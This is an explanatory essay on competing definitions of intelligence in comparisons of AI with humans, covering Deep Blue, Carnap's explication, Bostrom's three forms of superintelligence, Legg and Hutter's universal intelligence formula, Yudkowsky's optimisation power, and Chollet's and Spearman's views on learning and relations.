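# What "intelligence" means when AI is compared with humans, and whether more processing alone makes a system more powerful

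## What is being compared, and with whom

When people compare artificial intelligence (AI) with humans, they use the word "intelligence" in at least two common senses: the power to bring about chosen outcomes, and the ability to grasp relations between things and apply them to new cases. The difference matters when asking whether a system with no better ideas than human ones could still become far more powerful than humans, simply by reading more, working faster and running in many copies at once. Some people think this is obviously possible, and others think this view confuses quantity with intelligence.

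### A chess match

Chess supplied the best-known case. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built at IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games. No reigning champion had lost a match to a machine under tournament conditions before. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's own history of the project, the machine worked by brute force, with 32 processors evaluating 200 million positions a second. Kasparov managed about three, by the estimate in APS News' *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2002). At that rate he would have needed a little over two years without sleep to get through what the machine covered in one second. (The three is a rough figure, and a position that a grandmaster looks at is probably a different unit of work from a position that a chip scores.)

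Kasparov gave conflicting answers about whether Deep Blue was more intelligent than he was. After losing the opening game of an earlier match, in 1996, he said he "could feel a new kind of intelligence across the table". He then won that match by avoiding positions that gave the computer a concrete goal to calculate toward, and afterwards called its intelligence "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind".

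John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ran into the same difficulty in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which ought to count in Deep Blue's favour, at least at chess. But he also complained that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and he compared the contest to build winning programs to geneticists racing fruit flies. He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not yet understand how to do the task efficiently.

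Much of this disagreement goes away once four things have separate names. Capability is what a system can do. Deep Blue was about as capable as the best human player at chess, and could do nothing else. Efficiency is how much a system achieves for the resources it uses. The match was close, so Kasparov must have got tens of millions of times more out of each position he examined. Throughput is how much material a system reads, or how many attempts it makes, per unit of time, and Deep Blue led by the same factor. Impact is how far a system changes the world outside it, whatever its inner workings. Deep Blue had very little, since it could only choose chess moves. This excludes the work of IBM's engineers, who applied lessons from the project to other computing problems, as APS News reports.

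So Deep Blue was highly capable in one narrow domain, wasteful, immensely fast and not powerful at all in the everyday sense. Its speed made it strong at chess, but so did its chess knowledge. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped to improve that knowledge between the two matches, and the machine could draw on a century of grandmasters' opening games. Every later system raises the same question of how much of its result comes from search (looking ahead through possible moves) and how much from knowledge.

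### Language models in outline

The systems that people now compare with humans are mostly language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well in an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results. To write, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. For several current models, this is a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to complete a task. The harness is the software that gives the model those tools and manages its memory,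 and the same model can do much better in one harness than in another. Because a trained model is a file, its owner can load it onto thousands of machines and run a copy on each at the same time. All the copies start with the same knowledge, and each has its own context window.

These systems have Deep Blue's advantage in throughput, but over most kinds of text instead of one game. McCarthy cited a conjecture by the psychologist Arthur Jensen that all normal humans share the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy took to be things like speed and memory. He wrote that computer programs were the reverse, because they had plenty of speed and memory but lacked mechanisms. His explanation was that programs could hold only the mechanisms their designers understood well enough to put in. That does not fit language models, whose mechanisms nobody writes by hand.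 But the question he raised, whether extra speed and memory can make up for a missing mechanism, is still open.

### One word, perhaps two concepts

Psychologists have twice asked one another what "intelligence" means, without reaching an agreed definition. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading investigators, and in 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected those of twenty-four experts in a book. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, note that sorting the 1986 book's twenty-four definitions took fifty-five categories and combinations of categories, and they suggest that expert opinion may have grown farther apart between 1921 and 1986. In 1921 Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking, while others stressed adapting or learning. In 1986 Anne Anastasi preferred to treat it as a quality of behaviour, not of the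 individual.

Urbina and Dillon attribute part of the trouble to intelligence tests being developed before psychologists had thought much about what they measured. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful test in 1905, and by 1923 Edwin Boring said, half in jest, that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. This definition works poorly for people and even worse for machines. A child who can repeat back a long string of digits tends to do well at other mental tasks, so the exercise is useful in a test. But as McCarthy pointed out, even a very limited computer can do it easily, and this is no evidence of what else the computer can do.

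Both uses of the word long predate AI systems. Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a single general factor runs through all mental abilities, equated that factor with grasping and applying relations. David Wechsler, whose tests overtook Binet's, defined intelligence as a capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. The two best-known technical definitions differ in a similar way. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by the goals it achieves across many environments, while François Chollet measures it by how efficiently the agent acquires new skills.

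The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found similar confusion over the word "probability", and his method for resolving it is a good model. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists his four tests for the replacement.

- *Similarity.* People should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Considerable differences are fine if they pay for themselves: biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept served research better.
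- *Exactness.* The rules for using the concept should be clear enough to connect it with the rest of science.
- *Fruitfulness.* The concept should help people to state general laws or prove theorems.
- *Simplicity.* This matters least, and comes in only once a candidate has done well on the other three.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether an explication is correct, only whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. The philosopher Joseph Chen illustrates why similarity is needed with a definition of intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. This definition could meet the other three criteria and would still fail, because it is too far from what people mean by intelligence.

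In a 1950 book, Carnap found that scholars who were criticising one another's definitions of probability were trying to define two different things. One was the degree to which evidence supports a statement, as when a scientist calls a theory probable. The other was relative frequency in the long run, as when a gambler says how often a die will land on six. Each camp had been criticising the other for failing to define something it wasn't trying to define.

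Mixing up two senses can also produce false conclusions out of assumptions that all look true. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that several plausible statements about evidence "confirming" a hypothesis together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap traced the absurdity to another ambiguity. Write $P(H \mid E)$ for the probability of hypothesis $H$ given evidence $E$. Sometimes "E confirms H" means that $H$ is likely given $E$:

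$$P(H \mid E) > t$$

for some threshold $t$. Sometimes it means that $E$ makes $H$ more likely than it was before:

$$P(H \mid E) > P(H).$$

Evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. This satisfies the second condition, but the hypothesis is still very probably false. Some of Hempel's assumptions hold for one meaning and some for the other. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Carnap admitted that he had confused them in parts of his book's first edition.

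The same mistake is easy to make when arguing about AI. "This system gets more done than people do, so it must understand more" infers intelligence as grasp from intelligence as outcomes. "It does not really understand anything, so it cannot become powerful" makes the reverse inference, from a lack of grasp to limited outcomes. Either conclusion might be true, but each needs a further argument about how much grasp a given outcome requires.

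Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also uses Carnap's tests, but to find a single concept rather than two. He applies them to six definitions, looking for one that covers both humans and AI, because he expects two meanings under one name to cause misunderstanding. He settles on the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. These still seem to be two concepts. An excellent forecaster with no means of acting has the first ability but not the second, so anyone who wants to know how that forecaster will affect the world needs to consider the two separately.

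Peter Strawson objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that the original problem often arose from the vagueness. Both seem partly right about intelligence. Somebody who asks whether machines will outthink us may have a definite worry that neither replacement, outcomes or relations, captures, though the worry is easier to identify once the two are separated. A concept can also be split in the wrong place. David Lewis, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, agreed with Carnap that there are two concepts of probability but thought Carnap had not picked quite the right two. The division of intelligence into outcomes and relations may need a similar correction.

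### Faster, more numerous, or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in what ways a mind could be ahead of ours. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he called human brain power "arguably" the chief factor limiting how fast civilization develops. If that is right, almost any increase in brain power should matter. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms that an increase could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

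A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It suits tasks that can be split into parts, and it improves with more minds or better organisation. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, give Bostrom's condition for this kind as vastly outperforming any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot. It need not be any faster than humans.

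The guide illustrates the difference between the forms with the task of finding a fact on the internet. Somebody working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A group also has to spend time and effort communicating. But it may benefit from variety, since people bring different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one language model start out with much less of this variety.

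Bostrom holds that each form could eventually build the others, so all three have the same *indirect* reach even though they suit different tasks at first. The line between speed and quality is blurry. A person with Deep Blue's program and enough paper could work out its moves by hand, but at three positions a second, they would need about 380 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. Whether that is a difference of speed or of quality depends largely on what "in practice" means in the definition of quality.

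The collective form may also fail to scale. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a sceptical essay, disputes the hope that socialising AI agents will produce a superintelligence. It points out that groups can also be collectively stupid, and that academic science shows diminishing returns. A commenter under the reading-group guide claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, but did not post the data, so the figure deserves little weight. The best reply came from a researcher on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), who had published one of the field's simple early experiments and found that each later one had to be far more complicated. On that account, the problems got harder, and there is a limit to how much improved organisation would help.

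### Which humans?

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence and a form of superiority, they would still have to decide whom to measure the machine against: an average person, an expert, a team or an institution. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that the usual choice, a single person taking a test, leaves out most of what makes humans intelligent. Nobody invents a language alone, and scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and earlier generations' work. Groups with varied perspectives and good coordination can outperform their ablest members. They therefore consider it a category error to compare AI with individuals, and call the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence "more hype than insight".

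The premise seems right, but the conclusion seems too strong. If human intelligence is mostly collective, then beating one person at an exam is little evidence that a machine could beat a research institute, and that claim needs different evidence. But it doesn't follow that no machine could do it. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger add that AI systems do not cooperate and process information in isolation, but developers already run groups of agents that divide up a task and pass messages to one another. Language models also learn from humanity's collective written record. That record is lopsided, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say, with around 80% of online content in just ten languages, but it contains much more than any one person has read.

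There is also no natural scale at which to make the comparison. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* points to ants, which build cities of millions although each ant has a very small brain, and concludes that one can argue for the nest, the single mind or the nation-state as the place where true intelligence arises. The choice of scale matters because a group can outperform its members in one respect and only match them in another. The reading-group guide gives the example of a retail chain, which can spend months designing procedures against theft that no single employee would have come up with, but when somebody pockets a packet of chewing gum, it reacts no faster than the nearest employee.

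Even the 1997 chess match between Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue was less of a contest between two individuals than it looked, because both drew on other people's work. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue with a grandmaster's advice, and it used openings from a hundred years of other people's games. Kasparov had grown up studying many of the same games.

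## Intelligence as the ability to bring about chosen outcomes

If intelligence is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, then how intelligent Deep Blue and Kasparov are depends on how reliably each wins at chess and how well each would achieve other goals in other situations. Their reliance on other people's games doesn't count against either of them.

### Why judge by results

Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They use "agent" more broadly than AI companies do, to mean anything that receives information and acts on it, including a rat.

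This breadth is much of the definition's appeal. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, which is little help with machines that may differ by many orders of magnitude. Experimenters cannot tell a rat the purpose of an exercise, so they reward the behaviour they want and watch how quickly the rat learns it. The same procedure works on a person or a program.

The view also reflects what matters to the people affected. A company losing customers to an automated competitor has the same problem whether the competitor understands the business or merely searches through millions of possible prices.

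Defenders of this definition also claim that it avoids explaining one obscure word with another. Legg and Hutter object that Terman's definition only replaces the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thinking.

The outcomes have to be ones the agent is aiming at. If the standard were simply the number of offspring, Legg and Hutter note, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Luck shouldn't count either. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Players who answer "Yes" get the note, so after a dozen rounds any sensible player says "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round thirteen. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say "No" and live, but that would not make them intelligent. The definition therefore has to average over many situations, and the difficulty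 is deciding how to take the average.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter model every situation as an exchange of signals. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the agent does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent always aims to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so the task could be winning a game, solving a puzzle or finding food.

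The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ stands for the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. How the agent arrives at its choices is left open.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
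- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is very simple in this sense, because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.

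Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid picking a number for how much later rewards matter, and the cap on total reward lets them do so. That number can determine which agent is better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round, while another earns 0.2 a round for eighty rounds of exploring and 1.0 a round after that. The first leads by 90 to 36 after a hundred rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after a thousand. Under the cap, each environment has its own timetable of rewards, and the formula adds them up.

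A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. (Real descriptions would be far longer.)

| Environment | Description | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.2 + 0.03125 \times 0.1 \approx 0.253$. The generalist scores $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.125 \times 0.7 + 0.03125 \times 0.6 \approx 0.256$. So the generalist is slightly more intelligent, even though it does much worse in the environment that counts most.

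On the full measure, Deep Blue scores very low. Chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is tiny, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The basic program outranks Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, and a measure of *general* intelligence should rank them this way. Legg and Hutter are less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses, so they think it possible that some learning algorithms score about as well as people do.

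AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be used directly to test it. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by generating random programs, treating each as an environment, and averaging an agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011) pursued this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, though they accept that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

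### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the programming language. In a language where "play chess" is a single built-in command, chess is a very simple environment. Using the formula therefore requires choosing a reference machine, which is in effect the language for writing the descriptions.

In the toy example, suppose a different language makes environment A's description one bit shorter. Environment A's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the specialist now wins, 0.478 to 0.406, even though neither agent has changed.

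For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters. A translator program lets any general-purpose language imitate any other, so switching languages changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of the translator. If the translator is 100 bits long and the description is a million, the difference is negligible. But the formula puts complexity in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter conceded that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

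Eight years later Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that in general there is no limit to how much the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Some reference machine gives this environment a very short description and therefore an enormous weight. Measured with that machine, doing nothing comes as close as you like to the maximum possible intelligence. The choice of machine can also bring AIXI's score down almost to zero. Leike and Hutter look up AIXI's first move, then put nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes that move forever and rewards every other. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

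These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say we should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a good account of which machines are natural. They discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find the machines that are easiest for other machines to imitate, but his calculation turned out to have no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related point in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. As he reads it, the theory identifies an agent that does best on average under one particular probability distribution over problems. He doubts that anything could be universally intelligent in this sense if no distribution is objectively correct.

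A worse practical problem seems to be that the measure gives very little weight to the world we live in. A description of a hospital or a stock market would presumably be far longer than the rules of chess, so an agent's performance there barely affects its score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a car driven by AIXI, which would begin with no knowledge of roads. Nobody should want to ride in it. Google's driving system would be much safer, even though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Anyone who likes the outcomes view because it tracks what matters to those affected should find this awkward.

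### Why favour simple environments?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but reject the simplicity weighting. The weighting applies a version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, and Manski has argued against such appeals for years. He and Dominitz say that "simplicity" is a vague term that people interpret very differently, and that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In nature, simple and complex things exist together, as when elementary particles make up planets and organic molecules make up mammals. They grant that machine-learning theory offers a justification for preferring simple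 hypotheses, but it is based on how well predictions carry over to new data and does not assume that the truth is simple.

The charge of vagueness is only half right. Kolmogorov complexity (the technical name for $K$) is exact once a reference machine has been chosen, but nobody knows how to choose one. As for likelihood, Legg and Hutter have a second reason for the weighting. They want a test to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor, because they consider that the intelligent thing to do. IQ tests already do this. A candidate asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 can defend the answer 58 with a fourth-degree polynomial that fits all four numbers, but will still be marked wrong.

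A measure must also weight some environments more heavily than others. There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. And according to the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, every method does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems of certain kinds, so a measure that favoured no environments could not rank methods.

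Dominitz and Manski would rather use ordinary decision theory. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and discards any "dominated" action, meaning one for which another action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. They then choose among the remaining actions by some reasonable rule, accepting that usually no rule is best in every state. This is sensible advice for a doctor choosing between two treatments, but it can't replace the formula, because another theorem of Leike and Hutter's shows that discarding dominated policies eliminates nothing, not even bad policies, when all computable environments are considered. For any policy and any rival, some environment leads both to the point where they first act differently, then rewards the first policy forever and the rival never. Anyone who wants to rank agents therefore has to say that some environments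 matter more than others.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a more radical objection from pluralists, who think that performances in different environments have no common scale. Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This would work very badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that steers by landmarks would do better. On the pluralist view, each animal is well suited to its own surroundings, and a weighted sum of the two performances measures nothing real. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this position, which is that every surviving species then counts as intelligent in its own niche and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

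A less ambitious option is to choose the weights openly, according to what someone cares about. A hospital could score a system on the hospital's own work and ignore other environments. The score would measure how well the system does that work, though it would not measure universal intelligence.

### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a different way of measuring success in two essays of 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power* and *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. If there are $N$ outcomes in all, and $n$ of them are at least as good as the one the agent brought about, then the agent's optimisation power is

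$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

bits. Landing in the best half is worth one bit, in the best quarter two, and in the best thousandth about ten. Each further bit means hitting a target half the size.

A safe with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, only one of which opens it. Anyone who opens it has picked out one state from 10,000, or about 13.3 bits of optimisation power. A burglar who tries the combinations one by one may need 10,000 tries, while a locksmith who can feel when each dial is right needs at most 40. Both exert the same optimisation power because they achieve the same outcome.

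Most people would call the locksmith cleverer, and this is roughly why Yudkowsky divides by the resources used. In the worst case, the locksmith gets 250 times as many bits per try as the burglar. Without the division, a large enough blind search would count as highly intelligent, even though it would need about twice as many tries for each extra bit. He also requires the optimisation to work across domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can look at both and learn to build either. He therefore defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*.

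Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to their definition of intelligence and called this "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat had human-level abilities, we would not think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their definition does penalize slow learning, since an agent that needs many rounds to learn something misses the rewards available in those rounds. But it doesn't penalize computation inside the agent. Trying combinations on a real safe would lower a burglar's score under their formula, but not if he could simulate the safe perfectly and try them in his head.

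It isn't obvious which resources to divide by, either. Kasparov was far more efficient than Deep Blue per chess position examined, but the ratio would be different per year of preparation or per watt. The number of bits also depends on how one counts outcomes. If the only possibilities are "open" and "shut", opening the safe is worth one bit instead of 13.3. So Yudkowsky's measure depends on a choice of description, much as Legg and Hutter's does.

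Which version to use depends on what you want to know. An engineer deciding which method to develop further should care about bits per unit of resources. The owner of the safe should care about the total, because they lose the money regardless of how many resources were used to open it.

### Intelligence or power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think the discussion would go better without the word. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that intelligence is not the property at stake when we ask about the effects of AI. What matters is power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans can change the planet's climate and ancient humans could not, but the two differ very little biologically. The difference lies in knowledge, tools and technology. Compared with people who had none of these, they suggest, we are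 already something like superintelligent. From this they conclude that AI systems, as tools, can add to human power, and that policy should concentrate on how much power people hand over to the systems. (They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which is a separate claim.)

Two equally intelligent systems can differ in power. Suppose one copy of a language model has a bank account and an internet connection, and another is kept on a disconnected laptop. The copies are equally capable, but only the first can do much. Legg and Hutter's formula would give both the same score, because it treats the available actions as given and measures how well an agent uses them.

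But the example of ancient and modern humans also suggests that a huge increase in power does not require a better brain, since people with much the same brains became enormously more powerful by accumulating knowledge and tools. This lends support to the view that an AI system with no better concepts than ours could have far more impact. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the knowledge and tools took many generations and large societies to build, and that people will have the new tools too. Whether this reply is enough depends on who controls the AI systems and how much a system can obtain for itself. Power depends partly on what others grant, but somebody who is good at achieving goals will often be good at acquiring the means.

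### Judging by behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues judged current systems by their results and answered yes. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say we judge other people by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads to check for understanding, and that we should judge machines the same way.

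They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle one includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top one requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, reports that they conclude the best language models already meet the first two. On conversation, she cites a March 2025 experiment by other researchers at the university, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

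Chen and colleagues' view is only partly about outcomes, because they judge a system by its performance but don't require it to pursue anything. They compare current models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately when asked and never acts on its own. Such an oracle would be very useful to someone with goals, and could have a great effect through them, without bringing about outcomes it had chosen.

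*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature*, argues that the comparison treats both humans and language models as black boxes, when only humans are. We don't fully understand how human minds produce their behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from them. Engineers built language models and know they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. In his view, this already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence as well. Establishing general intelligence would require cognitive behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

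This seems to set a standard that no machine could meet, because everything a computer does can be fully explained by its program, inputs and hardware. By the same standard, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The mechanism is also less well understood than the reply suggests. Knowing that training rewarded a model for predicting tokens doesn't tell us how the trained model predicts them. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

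The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better argument from mechanism in the comments at Daily Nous. A look-up table listing a good reply to every possible conversation could pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. When we attribute intelligence to another person, we are looking for the best explanation of what they do, and it is relevant that they have a human brain and aren't secretly using a phone. He adds that a shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that people have been making convincing imitations.

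Legg and Hutter had already considered the philosopher Ned Block's look-up table, and answered, "We simply do not care". If the table succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the ability they set out to measure. They treat understanding the same way. Their formula already includes any effect it has on performance, and they aren't interested in it otherwise.

This answer works in principle for somebody asking what a system will do to the world, but it depends on having seen how the system performs in every situation, which nobody has. An evaluator sees a few thousand results and has to guess the rest. A table of memorised answers and a program that works the answers out could get the same marks on every question so far, then do very differently on the next one. So even if only outcomes count, how a system works matters as evidence about results nobody has seen yet, which is a weaker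 version of Maudlin's point.

### Speed and memory

On the outcomes view, speed and memory count as intelligence wherever they improve results. Some of Legg and Hutter's examples illustrate this for memory. Their basic program, which keeps a table of what paid off after each observation, fails in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because the right action depends on what it did last. The program succeeds when its table also covers its last two actions.

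The improved program still fails on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward now and climbing gives nothing until the slide down. Over two rounds, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but the program counts only the next reward. A version that adds up the next two rewards climbs. The first improvement gave the program more memory and the second made it look one step further ahead, but neither gave it a better concept of anything. In general, each of these changes raises the program's score.

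Speed matters less directly, because in the formal model the environment waits for the agent to move. Two agents that always make the same choices get the same score, even if one takes a second over each choice and the other takes a century. Real environments mostly don't wait. If the model includes the passage of time, a slow agent in effect does nothing for most of the rounds, so its score drops. Easwaran reads Alan Turing as having held a view in which speed matters in this way. A universal computer can imitate any other computer but usually runs much more slowly than the original, which he thinks could make it much less intelligent.

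Others who judge by performance would not go so far. In Johnson's account, Chen and colleagues treat speed and efficiency as things that general intelligence may produce, not as part of it. Yudkowsky's definition, which divides a system's optimisation power by the resources it uses, falls in between. Extra speed and memory can add to that power, but they also add to the resources, so they make the system more intelligent only if the power grows faster than the resources do.

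Even on the most generous version of this definition, extra processing counts as added intelligence only where results can still improve. An agent guessing how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed does best by always saying "one", which is right half the time. More processing can't improve on that.

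## Intelligence as grasping relations and learning from few examples

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it succeeds, whether it understands its situation or looks up the answer. Many psychologists and some AI researchers think this leaves out what "intelligence" mainly means, which is seeing how things relate and applying that to something new without much practice. They treat results only as evidence of intelligence, and sometimes as poor evidence.

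### Buying skill

The best argument for this view is that developers can raise a system's skill at one task without necessarily making it better at others. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes two ways to do this. Developers can write knowledge of the task into the system, or they can give it unlimited practice.

An engineer who solves a question from an IQ test can write a program that prints the solution. Chollet considers this program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, because all the intelligence involved was the engineer's. Practice can also produce skill without intelligence. A program could store every situation it encounters in a video game together with a good move, then handle each new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it could play any video game well, but it would start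 the next game with no stored moves.

Real systems are less extreme, but some have the same weakness. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, within days players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

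Chollet argues that playing chess well is good evidence of general ability in a person, but much weaker evidence in a machine whose makers programmed it to play. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and whatever let them learn chess would probably have let them learn many other things. Critics can therefore judge Kasparov and Deep Blue differently without a double standard, even if the two play equally well. This answers the writer Pamela McCorduck's complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts by saying, every time a computer does something clever, that it isn't thinking.

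The argument gets weaker as a system gains more skills. Giving a system one skill is easy compared with giving it thousands. And if a system does well at tasks its developers never thought of, it has probably learned something general.

### Relations and analogies

If intelligence isn't skill, one alternative is the psychologist Spearman's 1923 description, the "eduction of relations and correlates", where "eduction" means drawing out. Someone who sees that "hot" and "cold" are opposites has educed a relation. Someone who starts with "tall" and the relation "opposite" and comes up with "short" has educed a correlate. Answering the question "hot is to cold as tall is to what?" requires both.

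John Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test from the 1930s, requires the same two steps without words. A typical item is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right one missing. Suppose each row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, from left to right, and the figures have one stripe in the top row, two in the middle and three in the bottom. The missing figure must be a triangle with three stripes. Test-takers need no vocabulary or general knowledge, though they can still practise the format.

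Spearman's description doesn't specify which relation to draw out. "Hot" also has one letter fewer than "cold", and by that relation "table" would be as good an answer as "short". In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a way of choosing, which she called structure mapping. Her best-known example compares an atom, as physicists once pictured it, with the solar system. People who understand the comparison ignore the sun's properties, such as being yellow, and carry over relations between objects. The sun attracts and outweighs the planets, which revolve around it, so the nucleus should attract and outweigh the electrons, which should revolve around it.

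But the sun is also hotter than the planets, and nobody concludes that the nucleus is hotter than the electrons. Gentner argued that this is because people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Attraction and the difference in mass help explain why planets revolve around the sun, while the difference in temperature does not. A good analogy therefore carries over relations between relations, such as one fact causing another.
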